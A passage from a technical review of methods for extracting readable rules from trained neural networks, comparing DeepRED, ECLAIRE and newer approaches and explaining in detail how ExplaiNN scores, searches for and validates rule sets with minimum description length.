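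DeepRED can succeed here because it learns the small steps separately. To find the rule for the first pair, it needs only the four combinations of those two inputs, whatever the values of the other six. In a four-input version, the examples 0011, 1101, 1000 and 0110 would be enough, since they contain every combination of the first pair, of the second pair, and of the results from the two pairs. A black-box tree would need to see all 16 inputs. However, substitution hides this structure in the final rule set, which had 128 rules with eight terms each because conjunctions of inputs cannot express the task more briefly.

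On the handwritten digits, where training determined what the hidden units do, the result was reversed. The black-box tree reached about 94% fidelity with eight terms in total, while DeepRED needed 120,426 for the same fidelity. On two artificial tasks with five inputs, each method won once. DeepRED did better on the task whose correct rules compared two inputs, as in x₃ > x₄. A single unit can compute such a comparison, but a tree that tests one input at a time has to approximate it with many steps.

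ECLAIRE may succeed on XOR for a similar reason, with the hidden layer dividing the problem into easier ones. For example, a condition on a hidden layer might hold only when the first feature is high and the second is low. Each feature on its own gives some information about whether the condition holds, so C5.0 can find the condition from the inputs even though it cannot find XOR directly.

Some of ECLAIRE's improvement on MAGIC and MiniBooNE may come from voting. Its final set combines rules from every hidden layer, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compare this to a random forest, in which many trees vote to reduce the effect of individual errors. They did not test a random forest trained on the network's answers, so the gains could come from the hidden layers or from the extra votes. Adding the inputs as another layer improved the result on Letters without providing any new information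 about the hidden units, which fits the voting explanation. On MiniBooNE, leaving out some of the hidden layers roughly halved the time and the number of rules but reduced fidelity very little, so those layers must have contributed much the same information as the others.

The program that learns the trees can matter even more. On the Letters test, switching to CART, another tree program, raised the black-box baseline from 60.3% to 85.2% with 1,094 rules. With CART, ECLAIRE reached 85.3% with 3,706 rules, or 88.8% with 4,800 rules when the inputs were included. So for a deep network, it seems sensible to try a well-chosen black-box tree first and use the hidden layers if the tree fails, as it did on XOR.

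### Why the rule counts varied so much

The number of rules that DeepRED and REM-D extracted varied widely between runs. On XOR, REM-D extracted an average of 3,337 rules with a standard deviation of 6,281, and DeepRED extracted an average of 9,150 with a standard deviation of 16,010. ECLAIRE's standard deviation was 16. Shams and colleagues had attributed the variation in REM-D to the networks themselves, since different random starting weights might lead to hidden layers that are easier or harder to interpret.

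Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues blame substitution instead. Decision trees are sensitive to their training data, so a slightly different sample can give a tree with more or fewer rules. When each term has its own tree, substitution multiplies these differences. If one split of the data gives four rules for each of three terms and another gives six, the totals are 64 and 216. A second layer widens the gap. ECLAIRE uses one tree for the whole condition, so getting six rules instead of four adds only two to the total.

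This explanation fits the pattern well, because ECLAIRE also depends on the hidden layers and its counts were much more stable, but it may be incomplete. A more direct test would change the network and the examples used for extraction one at a time.

### Keeping the chain of rules

Substitution is unnecessary unless the final rules must mention only inputs. *xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) keeps the intermediate rules. Like DeepRED, it works backward from the output, learning trees that link each pair of adjacent layers. It then writes the results as a logic program, a set of linked rules from which a solver derives conclusions for a given input. The language, answer set programming, allows "not", so a rule can apply when a condition does not hold.

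Their worked example is a network with two binary inputs that predicts 1 if exactly one of them is 1. It has four units in the first hidden layer and two in the second. The extracted program uses just one unit from each layer, called v and u here:

- if u ≤ −0.37, then class 0; otherwise class 1
- if v ≤ 0.22 or v > 0.75, then u ≤ −0.37
- if both inputs are 0, then v ≤ 0.22
- if both inputs are 1, then v > 0.75.

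A reader can follow each step of the calculation. The activation of unit v is low when both inputs are 0 and high when both are 1, and u responds the same way to both cases. Substitution would leave only the statement that equal inputs give class 0. Trieu and Son state that the program grows in proportion to the network, but acknowledge that a large program may be hard to inspect by eye.

Trieu and Son also tested the system on XOR data with ten features, like the data used for ECLAIRE. The networks had a single hidden layer with 32 to 128 units and were 95.1% to 96.3% accurate, while the extracted programs were 92.6% to 94% accurate. On one of these network designs, ECLAIRE's accuracy ranged from about 65% to 99.5% across different splits of the data. A network with one hidden layer has no rules between hidden layers, so this experiment does not show how well a longer chain would work. Trieu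 and Son measure fidelity by comparing the program's accuracy with the network's, but two models that are each right 94% of the time can disagree in up to 12% of cases.

Keeping the hidden units in the rules can help in choosing a smaller network. For a harder task with three relevant features, Trieu and Son scored each unit by how often it occurs in the rules' conditions and conclusions. Only a few of the 128 units had high scores. Trieu and Son then trained a network with ten hidden units, which was 92.1% accurate, compared with 91.9% for the larger one.

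### Rules from the first hidden layer

*Bern2Edge* (Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids substitution in a different way, by taking its conditions only from the first hidden layer, whose units depend directly on the inputs. The method is designed for small, low-power hardware. It first trains a compact network to imitate a larger one. During training, each unit in the compact network learns the shape of its own activation function, a curve called a Bernstein polynomial.

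The program places cut-offs for each unit's weighted sum at the peaks, troughs and points of inflection of these curves, and adds some evenly spaced ones. A term states that the weighted sum lies in a particular interval. The program combines a few such terms into a rule and gives it the class that the network predicts most often for the examples the rule covers. It keeps rules that are consistent enough and cover enough examples, then selects a small set with little overlap. Cases that no rule covers go to a decision tree with at most four levels.

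On MAGIC, Gamal El-Din and colleagues used Bern2Edge to obtain 44 rules with 84.4% accuracy, compared with ECLAIRE's 396 rules and 84.6%. The rule counts are not directly comparable, because a term in ECLAIRE compares one input with a cut-off, whereas a term in Bern2Edge can restrict a weighted sum of three inputs. The additional tree can also have up to 16 leaves.

The comparison of fidelity is less reliable. On MAGIC, Gamal El-Din and colleagues report 91.8% for their rules and list 89.4% for ECLAIRE, but Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues reported 87.4% for ECLAIRE on that dataset and 89.4% on a breast cancer task. The correct figure would widen Bern2Edge's lead, but the two fidelities are not directly comparable because the methods extract rules from different networks. Bern2Edge's rules describe a network built with extraction in mind, so the result does not show that the method could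 explain an existing network equally well.

### Evolving a whole set of rules

Another approach starts with complete sets of rules and refines them until they imitate the network. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) does this with an evolutionary algorithm. It treats the network as a black box and shares only its name with the NeuroRule of 1995.

The program evolves a population of 100 rule sets over 200 generations. In each generation, it combines parts of successful sets and makes random changes, such as moving a cut-off, adding a term or deleting a rule. It scores each set by the set's fidelity to the network. The pattern language allows powers, coefficients and comparisons between two inputs, so it can express conditions like x₃ > x₄ directly.

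Scoring only the match with the network produced unwieldy rules, so Kodavanti and colleagues added a second goal, to use as few terms as possible. They tested both versions on networks trained on medical data, leaving out cases with extreme values. When training used the middle 80% of the data, the second goal cut the average number of terms from 103 to 6 for diabetes and from 132 to 7 for heart disease. Accuracy on ordinary new cases hardly changed, going from 72.0% to 72.4% for diabetes and from 90.0% to 89.3% for heart disease.

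Although the search aims for fidelity, Kodavanti and colleagues report only the accuracy of the finished rules. In one case, their figures still set an upper limit on fidelity. On breast cancer cases with extreme values, the rules were 92.5% accurate and the network 75.9%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 16.6% of these cases. Fidelity was therefore at most 83.4%.

The method can also work without the original training data, by running random inputs through the network and recording its outputs. Rules evolved this way were less accurate on real cases. For heart disease, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 83.5% in the version that did not limit the number of terms. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that many random inputs lie in regions where the network had little training data and is unreliable, so some of the rules' terms reproduce outputs that matter little for real patients.

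## ExplaiNN: scoring a set of rules between two layers

DeepRED and ECLAIRE look for rules that reproduce a network's answers. Fischer, Oláh and Vreeken (2021), in *What’s in the Box?*, wanted to know something else, namely which units act together and how information passes from layer to layer. Techniques already existed for drawing what a unit or a chosen group of units responds to, but they could not tell a researcher which groups to choose. The ExplaiNN method finds such groups and writes them as rules. With invented unit numbers, a rule might be:

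if the class is husky or malamute, then units 12, 40 and 77 tend to be active.

The condition comes from one layer and the conclusion from another, usually the layer before it. ExplaiNN starts at the output and works backward, against the direction in which the network computes, so the conclusion of this rule can become the condition of a rule about an earlier layer. The example describes what usually happens inside the network when the image shows one of these two sled dogs. It does not mean that the three units are enough to produce that answer, and they might be active for wolves as well.

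### A table of ones and zeros

To collect the data, Fischer and colleagues run the network on a dataset and mark each unit as active (1) or inactive (0) for each input. Many modern networks use the ReLU activation function, which returns 0 when a unit's total is negative and the total itself otherwise, so any activation above 0 counts as active. Each input gives one row, with a column for every unit in the two layers. If one of the layers is the output, its columns are the class labels. A tiny table might look like this:

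| Image | Husky | Malamute | Tabby cat | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A rule applies to a row if the row meets the rule's condition, and it holds if the row also meets the rule's conclusion. The rule "if husky or malamute, then h₁ and h₂" applies to the first four images and holds for the first three. From this point on, ExplaiNN uses only the table, not the weights.

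The table doesn't record how strongly each unit was active. Activations of 0.1 and 5 both become 1, even if a unit in the next layer responds only to the larger one. DeepRED keeps some of this information because it chooses a separate cut-off for each term. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge the loss and accept it in return for simple statements about which units are on.

Later work on language models gives some idea of how much the strength of activation matters. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features from a large set. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) forced each feature to be 0 or 1. The features then reconstructed the activations less accurately, and the language model predicted text less well when it used the reconstruction. Some features also became active on more than half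 of all tokens (words or pieces of words) and were impossible to interpret. Quirke and colleagues suspect that these features took over information that weak activations had carried. But *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference in reconstruction between a binary code and the baselines. In both studies, training could adapt the features to the on/off restriction. ExplaiNN applies its cut-off to a network already trained without that restriction, so it may well lose more.

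### "Or", "and" and the conditions in between

ExplaiNN uses M-of-N conditions, as MofN does, but finds them by counting rows instead of grouping weights. Each condition lists items, which are units or class labels, and requires at least l of them to be present. Setting l to 1 means "or", and setting it to the number of items means "and". The conclusion has the same form, with its own number k. Rules cannot include "not", so they cannot directly express that one unit keeps another inactive.

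The values between "or" and "and" make rules tolerant of noise. Suppose that five units belong together, but each is missing from a random 10% of the rows where the group should be active. A strict "and" of all five would cover only 59% of those rows, while a condition that requires at least four would cover 92%.

Class labels need "or" for a different reason. Each image has a single label, so no row meets the condition "husky and malamute". Without "or", a method would need separate rules for huskies and malamutes, and neither would show that the network uses the same units for both breeds.

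### Why separate thresholds give millions of rules

Finding rules in a table of ones and zeros is an old problem in data mining, where the rows are typically shopping baskets and the rules state which products people buy together. The usual approach reports every rule that is frequent enough and has high enough confidence, which is the share of rows meeting the condition that also meet the conclusion. Because it evaluates each rule separately, it reports the same regularity many times. If ten units in one layer and ten in the next are always active together, any of the 1,023 non-empty subsets of the first ten can be a condition and any of the 1,023 non-empty subsets of the second ten can be a conclusion. This gives 1,046,529 rules with 100% confidence, although one rule would express the same regularity.

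Much the same happens with real data. In *Sets of Robust Rules, and How to Find Them*, Fischer and Vreeken ran the standard algorithm, Apriori, on about 8,000 descriptions of mushrooms. It returned close to ten million rules, even though they required 90% confidence and a frequency of 10%. Their method, GRAB, described the same data with 65 rules.

Statistical tests do not solve the problem either, because when a program tests a huge number of candidates, some will pass by chance. On tables filled at random, one method that tests for significance and another that looks for frequent, noise-tolerant patterns both found up to millions of results. GRAB correctly found none.

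High confidence can also be uninformative. If a unit is active in 95 of 100 rows, a rule that predicts the unit is active will have high confidence, whatever the rule's condition.

### One score for the whole set

GRAB and ExplaiNN replace the separate thresholds with minimum description length, a principle that Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. Imagine someone who has to send the table to a receiver exactly, using as few bits as possible. The sender can first transmit some rules and then use them to shorten the description of the table. The total is

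L(D, M) = L(M) + L(D | M),

where D is the table and M the set of rules. L(M) is the number of bits needed to send the rules, and L(D | M) is the number needed to send the table to a receiver who already has them. The best set is the one with the smallest total. A rule that repeats another adds to L(M) without reducing L(D | M), so it makes the score worse.

*The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining* (Galbrun, 2020) describes the change as one from "mining collections of good patterns to mining good collections of patterns". Galbrun explains that nobody needs to send anything, because the method only compares lengths. A length can therefore include fractions of a bit, and the calculation can ignore any part of the length that is the same for every set of rules. The description still has to be exact, because otherwise a set of rules could get a short description by getting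 the data wrong.

Picking out one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits. In the baseline, the sender uses no rules between units and describes each column on its own. If a unit is active in a of the n rows, there are C(n, a) ways to choose those rows, so specifying them takes log₂ C(n, a) bits. The receiver also needs the number a. Fischer and colleagues account for this with a term called the parametric complexity, Lpc(n), which is 3.7 bits for 100 rows. Every set of rules includes this term for every column, so it cancels out when sets are compared.

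A rule shortens the description by narrowing down where a unit can be active. With rules, and before any corrections for errors, the cost of the table is

L(D | M) = sum over rules of log₂ C(rows where the rule applies, rows where it holds) + sum over units of log₂ C(n, active rows that no rule covers).

The receiver needs the columns in a rule's condition before using the rule, so rules cannot depend on each other in a circle. No such circle can arise when all the conditions come from one layer and all the conclusions from the other.

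### The bit count for one rule

Take 100 inputs and a unit that is active in 38 of them. All 38 are among the 40 inputs in which some other unit, which will serve as the condition, is active. Without a rule, the sender must pick out 38 rows from 100:

log₂ C(100, 38) ≈ 92.2 bits.

With the rule, the receiver already knows which 40 rows meet the condition. The sender only has to pick out 38 of those:

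log₂ C(40, 38) = log₂ 780 ≈ 9.6 bits.

No active rows are left over, so the rule saves 82.6 bits when encoding the table. The number of bits needed to encode the rule itself depends on what the receiver needs in order to use it. The figures below assume that the table contains only these two units.

| What the sender must state | Bits |
|---|---|
| Number of items in the condition (1) and in the conclusion (1) | 3.0 |
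| How many condition items must be present (l = 1) | 1.5 |
| Which units they are | 2.0 |
| In how many of the 40 rows the rule holds | 3.1 |
| Total | 9.7 |

The parts add up to 9.7 rather than 9.6 because of rounding. After paying this price, the rule still saves about 73 bits, so it belongs in the set. (The full score also charges for the number of rules, which adds about 1.5 bits here.)

The code for whole numbers, such as the sizes and l, uses fewer bits for smaller numbers. Sending 1 takes 1.5 bits, 2 takes 2.5 and 4 takes 4.5. Naming a unit takes −log₂ of its share of all the 1s in the table, so frequently active units take fewer bits. If the table had 1,000 equally active units, naming two of them would take about 20 bits instead of 2, but the rule would still save many more bits than it takes to encode.

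A less reliable rule may not save any bits. Suppose that only 15 of the 38 active rows are among the 40, which is about what chance would produce. The sender then needs 35.2 bits to identify those 15 and 74.4 bits to identify the other 23. The total of 109.6 bits is 17 more than the baseline, even before adding the bits needed to send the rule itself. In this example, the rule starts to save bits overall when it holds in at least 27 of the 40 rows.

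The score also rejects the uninformative rule about a unit that is active in 95 of 100 rows. Without the rule, listing the five exceptions takes only 26 bits. If the rule covered 40 of the active rows, listing the other 55 would take 96 bits, so the rule would make the description much longer despite its 100% confidence. Part of this increase arises because the formula wastefully chooses the 55 rows from all 100, although the rule already identifies 40 of them. But even choosing from the remaining 60 would save less than 4 bits compared with the 26-bit baseline, which is less than the number of bits needed to encode the rule.

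### Correcting errors in longer conclusions

When the conclusion has more than k items, the receiver cannot tell exactly which items are active from knowing that the rule holds, so the sender must add two tables of corrections. One covers the rows where the rule holds and marks the missing items. The other covers the rows where the rule applies but does not hold and marks any active items. Encoding each table takes log₂ C(cells, marked cells) bits, plus a few more to state how many cells it marks.

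For example, let A be active in 40 of 100 rows. In 22 of these, the units B, C, D and E are all active, and in another eight, exactly three of them are. The four units are inactive in all other rows, and each is active in 28 rows. The rule "if A, then at least 3 of {B, C, D, E}" holds in 30 of A's 40 rows. Stating which rows these are takes 29.7 bits, and marking the eight gaps among their 120 cells takes 39.6 bits. The other correction table is empty.

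| Description of B, C, D and E | Table | Price of rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit alone | 328.2 | 0 | 328.2 |
| Four rules, one for each unit | 129.5 | 48.1 | 177.6 |
| One rule with all four in the conclusion | 69.3 | 29.3 | 98.6 |

Four separate rules would all have high confidence, but they would not show that the units switch on and off together. The single rule takes fewer bits because the sender states only once which 30 rows are involved. If the conclusion required all four units, the rule would hold in just 22 rows, and the table would take at least 30 more bits to encode. The score can thus be used to choose k as well as l, by trying the possible values and keeping those that need the fewest bits.

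If the four units depended on A but were otherwise independent, the single rule would need many more corrections, and separate rules could be better. Fischer and Vreeken distinguish in this way the pair of rules "if A, then B" and "if A, then C" from the single rule "if A, then B and C".

*Exploring the Inner Life of Neural Networks with Robust Rules*, the supplement to the ExplaiNN paper, gives a similar example without corrections. Its table has 100 rows and four items, and the sender needs 375.9 bits to describe the table when describing each item separately. One rule with two items in its conclusion reduces the total to 284.4 bits, including 28.0 bits for the model.

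### How much depends on the code

The score has no threshold for the user to set, but it depends on how its designers chose to encode rules and data. Galbrun notes that such choices can favour some kinds of pattern and invite the accusation of "putting your fingers on the scale". In an example from Galbrun's survey, the simplest description of a table with nine rows and six columns takes 92.5 bits under one encoding and 118.2 under another. Description lengths are therefore only comparable within the same encoding.

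ExplaiNN's encoding favours short rules about units that are often active. Whether a rule is worth including also depends on the amount of data. With 1,000 inputs in the same proportions as in the first example, the saving would grow from 83 to about 840 bits, while encoding the rule would take less than two extra bits. A tendency too weak to justify a rule in a small dataset can therefore justify one in a larger dataset, even though the network is the same.

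### What ExplaiNN took from GRAB

Most of this score comes from GRAB, which Fischer and Vreeken published in 2019 for tables of any kind, such as records of where mammals live in Europe. GRAB already measured whole sets of rules by description length, allowed several items in a conclusion and used correction tables for noise. But its conditions were strict conjunctions, so a rule did not apply if even one item was missing.

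Fischer's thesis, *More than the sum of its parts* (2022), describes the main addition as a language that allows "or" on both sides of a rule. GRAB already let a rule hold when only some items of its conclusion were present, so the larger change was to the condition. Relaxing the condition as well let the search start from class labels and find the units that several classes share. It also made the search harder, because a program must choose l for every condition it considers.

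ExplaiNN also inherits a limitation that Fischer and Vreeken point out in GRAB: the score rewards only correlation. Two groups of units can be active for the same images because both respond to fur, even if the weights between them are close to zero. A rule linking them would shorten the description just as much as if one group drove the other.

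## ExplaiNN: the merging algorithm and what it found

The description length shows which of two rule sets is better, but a program still has to find good sets to compare. There are 2^(a+b) possible rules between a layer of a units and a layer of b units. For two layers of ten units, that is about a million rules, or 26 million counting every choice of the thresholds l and k. Any selection of these rules is a possible rule set, so no program can try every set.

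A program that adds the most helpful rule at each step is sure to come reasonably close to the best set of the same size if the score has two properties: adding a rule never makes the score worse, and a rule never helps more when the set already contains other rules. Fischer shows that the description length has neither property. A redundant rule makes the score worse, and a rule can help more when others are present. In Fischer's example, item B is present in 700 of 1,000 rows, and three other items that never occur together account for 500, 100 and 100 of these. If the set already has a rule for the 500, adding a rule for one of the smaller groups saves about 252 bits on B's remaining rows. If the set already has rules for the 500 and the other 100, adding the same rule saves 464 bits. The rule itself takes the same number of bits to describe in both cases.

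### From single units to groups

ExplaiNN therefore uses a greedy search, which takes the best step it can find and gives no guarantee of reaching the best set. Fischer and colleagues start from the observation that if a rule with several units in its conclusion describes the data well, a rule with the same condition and just one of those units should also do fairly well. So the program first finds rules for single units and then merges them:

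1. Start with the baseline, which has no rules.
2. Take one unit from the conclusion layer. For each unit in the condition layer, calculate the confidence of the rule "if this unit, then the chosen unit". Keep the units with a confidence above a cut-off θ (theta) and rank them.
3. Try the top-ranked unit as the condition, then the top two, the top three and so on, with every possible value of l. Add the rule that shortens the description most, if any does.
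4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every unit in the conclusion layer.
5. Compare all pairs of rules. If the conditions of two rules differ by at most μ (mu) items, try two ways of merging them. Both put all the units from the two conclusions into one conclusion. One uses the union of the conditions, which contains every item that is in either, and the other uses the intersection, which contains only the items that are in both.
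6. Carry out the merges that save the most bits, each time replacing the two old rules with the new one. Merges with no units in common in their conclusions do not affect each other, so the program can make several in one round.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 until no merge shortens the description.

With 20 candidate units, the ranking in step 3 reduces the number of groups the program tries from more than a million to 20. When the condition layer is the output, the program also needs only one value of l, since class labels require "or".

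### Two merges on six units

An example dataset has 100 images: 20 huskies, 20 malamutes and 60 tabby cats. The three class labels and three hidden units make six columns. Units h₁ and h₂ are active together for 15 of the huskies and 15 of the malamutes. Unit h₃ is active for the same 15 huskies, but for only nine of those 15 malamutes. None of the three units is active for cats. Let θ be 0.5 and μ be 1.

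For h₁ and h₂, both dog labels have 75% confidence, so they stay on the list, and the best condition is "husky or malamute". For h₃, malamute has only 45% confidence and drops out, which leaves "if husky, then h₃".

The rules for h₁ and h₂ have the same condition, so their union and intersection are identical. Merging them saves more than any other merge. In the next round, the conditions "husky or malamute" and "husky" differ by one item, which μ allows. The intersection, "if husky, then h₁, h₂ and h₃", would leave the malamute rows of all three units uncovered and raise the total to 196.8 bits. The union needs six corrections for the malamutes without h₃ but still shortens the description considerably.

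| Stage | Rules in the set | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 245.3 |
| After the search for single units | if husky or malamute, then h₁; if husky or malamute, then h₂; if husky, then h₃ | 162.7 |
| After the first merge | if husky or malamute, then h₁ and h₂; if husky, then h₃ | 125.0 |
| After the second merge | if husky or malamute, then at least 2 of {h₁, h₂, h₃} | 90.9 |

(The totals leave out terms that all four sets share and the small charge for the number of rules.)

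The second merge corrects an early mistake. The cut-off had removed malamute from the list for h₃, although a rule with both labels would have taken fewer bits. But the merged rule doesn't show that h₃ is active for 75% of huskies and 45% of malamutes.

### What θ and μ cost

The settings θ and μ both save time by making the search less thorough. They also let a user exclude rules that seem uninteresting, such as those with low confidence. The best scores come from setting θ to 0 and making μ large enough to allow every pair of rules. Both settings are thresholds on the search, although Fischer and colleagues call the method non-parametric and its score has no threshold for the user to set.

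A high θ can hide relationships that depend on several units at once. Suppose a unit is active exactly when three others are all active, and each of the three is active in a random half of the rows. Each has a confidence of only 25%. With θ at 0.3, the program would drop all three and never try the conjunction, even though it predicts the unit perfectly. Lowering θ does not always solve the problem, because the program takes its groups from the top of the ranking. If an unrelated unit has a higher confidence than the three, every group that contains all three will also contain the unrelated unit.

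### Worst-case bounds and reported times

Let a be the width of the condition layer, b the width of the conclusion layer and n the number of rows. According to the 2021 paper, the worst-case time grows as n × b × a³ for finding single-unit rules and as n × b⁴ × a for merging. Merging starts with at most b rules and each merge removes one, so there are at most b rounds. Each round compares up to b² pairs and may try a × b combinations of thresholds for each pair.

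If both layers double in width, the first bound grows by a factor of 16 and the second by a factor of 32. This growth is steep but far slower than that of exhaustive search, where going from ten to twenty units per layer raises the number of possible rules from a million to a trillion.

In the thesis, Fischer gives lower bounds of n × b × a log a and n × b⁴, which would make the work grow by factors of about 4 and 16. The bounds seem to leave out the time to try different values of l. This omission is reasonable when the conditions consist of class labels, but less so for rules between two hidden layers.

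The reported running times are much shorter than either version of the merging bound suggests. On ordinary hardware, Fischer and colleagues needed minutes for a network that recognises handwritten digits and for one that recognises flowers, and up to six hours for networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One of the ImageNet networks, VGG-S, has 4,096 units in its last hidden layer. With 4,096 units and 1,000 classes, b⁴ × a is about 2.8 × 10¹⁷ for every row of the table, or nine years per row at a billion steps a second. Presumably most pairs of rules have conditions too different to merge, and the search stops long before it has made b merges.

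The searches returned a few hundred rules for smaller networks and earlier layers, and up to 3,000 for larger networks and later layers. That is far fewer than the millions standard rule mining can produce, but still more than most people would read one by one.

### Recovering planted rules

Fischer and colleagues first tested the search on artificial tables of 10,000 rows, in which they planted between 10 and 500 rules with up to five items on each side. Each rule had a random confidence between 50% and 100%. The items in a condition never occurred together, just as class labels don't. They then flipped 0.1% of the entries and added five irrelevant columns. ExplaiNN found most of the planted rules and few others, and returned no redundant ones.

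In a second test, the items in a condition did occur together, and the researchers flipped up to 10% of the entries in tables with 100 planted rules. They report that the search remained robust even at 10%, where there is more noise than signal because the planted patterns fill only a small part of the table. These tests show that the greedy search works when the data contain rules of the form it looks for, but a real network may contain relationships of other forms.

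### Rules in a network that reads digits

The digit network was 99% accurate on test images. Its first two layers have 20 and 40 filters, respectively. A filter applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so it has one unit for each position. ExplaiNN looked for rules that link digits to particular positions within a filter.

Researchers commonly examine a filter by averaging its activation at each position over all images of a class, or by generating a prototype, an artificial image that activates it strongly. For one filter in the first layer, the averages just looked like the digits and the prototype looked like a maze. The rules picked out strokes that several digits share, such as the one at the top left of 4s and 9s. *Exploring the Inner Life of Neural Networks with Robust Rules* also describes a second-layer filter whose rule covers the top stroke of 0, 2,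 3, 5, 8 and 9, which suggests that the filter detects horizontal edges. Another filter was active around the digit instead of on it.

These results are among the easiest to check because each unit corresponds to a position in the image, so a reader can see whether the positions in a rule form a stroke.

### Dog faces, totem poles and other photographs

For ImageNet, Fischer and colleagues began with rules from class labels to the last hidden layer of VGG-S. The units in that layer have no position in the image, so the researchers generated one joint prototype for all the units in a rule's conclusion. One rule links seven dog breeds, including the pug, the Pekinese and the Shih-Tzu, to five units. The joint prototype shows the face that these breeds have in common, while the five units' individual prototypes are hard to interpret. This is good evidence for looking at units in groups, such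 as the one this rule identified.

Most of the published examples involve two to eight units. One group of units is associated with three birds with red beaks, another with three kinds of elephant with tusks, and a third with jackfruit and squirrel monkeys, whose heads resemble the fruit in shape and texture. Great Danes have three rules, each for a different coat. The prototype for the whole class mixes the three coats and is hard to interpret.

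Huskies and malamutes share one group of units, and each breed also has a group of its own. The prototypes seem to show a sharper head for huskies and fluffier fur for malamutes. The researchers label the husky group "Siberian husky AND NOT Malamute", but ExplaiNN's pattern language has no "not", so a rule with only huskies in its condition does not state that the units are inactive for malamutes. In the invented example, the search began with "if husky, then h₃", although h₃ was active for nearly half of the malamutes.

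The researchers found similar rules, including one for four curly-haired dog breeds, in GoogLeNet, which has a different architecture. GoogLeNet's prototypes were harder to read, which the supplement attributes to how they were generated.

Fischer and colleagues traced information through VGG-S by chaining rules from the labels back through two hidden layers to the last layer of filters. For the class "totem pole", the prototypes in the two hidden layers resemble carved animals, and the filters respond to parts of the object, such as the vertical pole and the roof-like shape at the top. A chain for nine dog breeds leads to side views of animals, with paws at the bottom of the image and faces and clouds at the top. The researchers see this as a sign of overfitting, because many training photographs show these dogs from the side.

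Such a chain can fail even when each of its rules usually holds. Suppose a group in one layer is active for 16 of 20 totem poles and for 84 other images, and a group in the layer before it is active for 80 of those 100 images. Both rules hold 80% of the time, but the earlier group could be inactive for all 20 totem poles. Checking each complete chain against the images would reveal such failures.

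### Cutting the weights that the rules point to

The strongest evidence that the rules reflect how the network classifies images comes from an intervention. For each ImageNet class, the researchers found the units linked to it by a rule and set the weights from those units to the class's output to zero. They compared this with zeroing the same number of randomly chosen weights to the same output. Zeroing the weights identified by the rules reduced accuracy much more for every class, in most cases to zero. The network often predicted a closely related class instead, such as spotted salamander for fire salamander or dumbbell for barbell.

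The result shows that the rules find units the output depends on. This is more than a correlation, since the researchers changed the network and observed the effect. But random weights are an easy baseline to beat. A class's output is a weighted sum, and training tends to give large positive weights to units that are usually active for that class, so cutting those weights is likely to do more damage than cutting random ones. A harder comparison would cut the largest weights, or those from the units most often active for the class. If that did equal damage, a simple ranking of units would be enough to explain the result without merged rules.

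A fall to zero accuracy can also exaggerate how much the network has lost. Suppose fire salamander typically scores 12 and spotted salamander 11. Cutting weights that contribute 1.5 to the fire salamander score lowers it to 10.5, so the network almost always predicts spotted salamander instead, even though most of the evidence for fire salamander remains. The mistakes with closely related classes fit this explanation.

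Cutting weights also tests only whether the units are necessary. Keeping the weights named in the rules and cutting the others would test whether the units are sufficient. The intervention covers only the last step of the network, so the rules between hidden layers still describe only correlations. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) raises this concern about research on activation patterns in general, questioning whether anyone can trust or verify the correlations such research finds.

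### Fine-tuning on flowers

Fischer and colleagues compared the original VGG-S with a version that was fine-tuned, or trained further, on about 8,000 photographs of 102 kinds of flower. They found rules for the flower classes in the fine-tuned network, then generated prototypes for the same units in both networks. The prototypes had almost identical shapes and patterns, with slightly stronger colours after fine-tuning.

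The researchers conclude that fine-tuning mostly changed how the network routes information and taught it few new features. This is plausible, since ImageNet contains many colours and textures that would help the network recognise flowers. But similar prototypes are only indirect evidence. A more direct test would be to retrain only the output weights and compare the accuracy with the fine-tuned network's.

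### Reading the images

Many of these findings depend on what people see in the prototypes. The researchers wrote the descriptions themselves, knowing which classes each rule named, and a totem pole is easier to see in a blurred image when one expects it. They also selected a few dozen examples from up to 3,000 rules. A fairer test would be to have people who do not know the labels match prototypes to classes.

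In later work on these images, *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) report that existing methods often produce unrecognisable images with repeated patterns. An image can also show things that merely accompany what a unit detects, such as grass around a bird when the unit responds to beaks. The clouds in the dog chain could be an example. VITAL adjusts an image until its activations are distributed like those of real photographs, giving more weight to activations that matter for the chosen unit. In several comparisons, including one with human participants, its images were easier to understand, although complex spatial arrangements remained difficult.

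Each row of ExplaiNN's table is a real image, so a reader can check a rule more simply by looking at the photographs for which it holds and those for which it fails.

### Later work

ExplaiNN works on two sets of units at a time, and the 2021 paper applies it to old image classifiers. The sets do not have to be neighbouring layers, so the method could also be applied to networks in which a layer takes input from several earlier ones. The researchers left transformers, the architecture behind current language models, for future work because the information in them is harder to visualise. Transformers also pass on sums that can be positive or negative, which makes it less clear what should count as an active unit.

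ExplaiNN seems to have no direct successor and no published use on a transformer. The project page of Fischer and colleagues offers the code from June 2021 and lists only the original paper. In the thesis, Fischer proposed adding "not" to the pattern language and developing patterns suited to transformers, but neither proposal appears to have led to a new version.

The group's closest work on language is *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues, 2021). It searches for combinations of input features that occur unusually often when a classifier is right or wrong. This can reveal which words are linked to errors, but it treats the classifier as a black box, so it gives no information about the hidden units.

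*Differentiably Discovering Sets of Rules* (2026), also from Vreeken's institute, introduces RuleNaps, a neural network that can handle hundreds of thousands of columns, compared with several thousand for ExplaiNN. Its weights encode the rules. RuleNaps rounds them to 0 or 1 when it calculates an output, so that a person can read them as rules, but adjusts them as continuous numbers. The paper's case study uses breast cancer data, not activations from another network.

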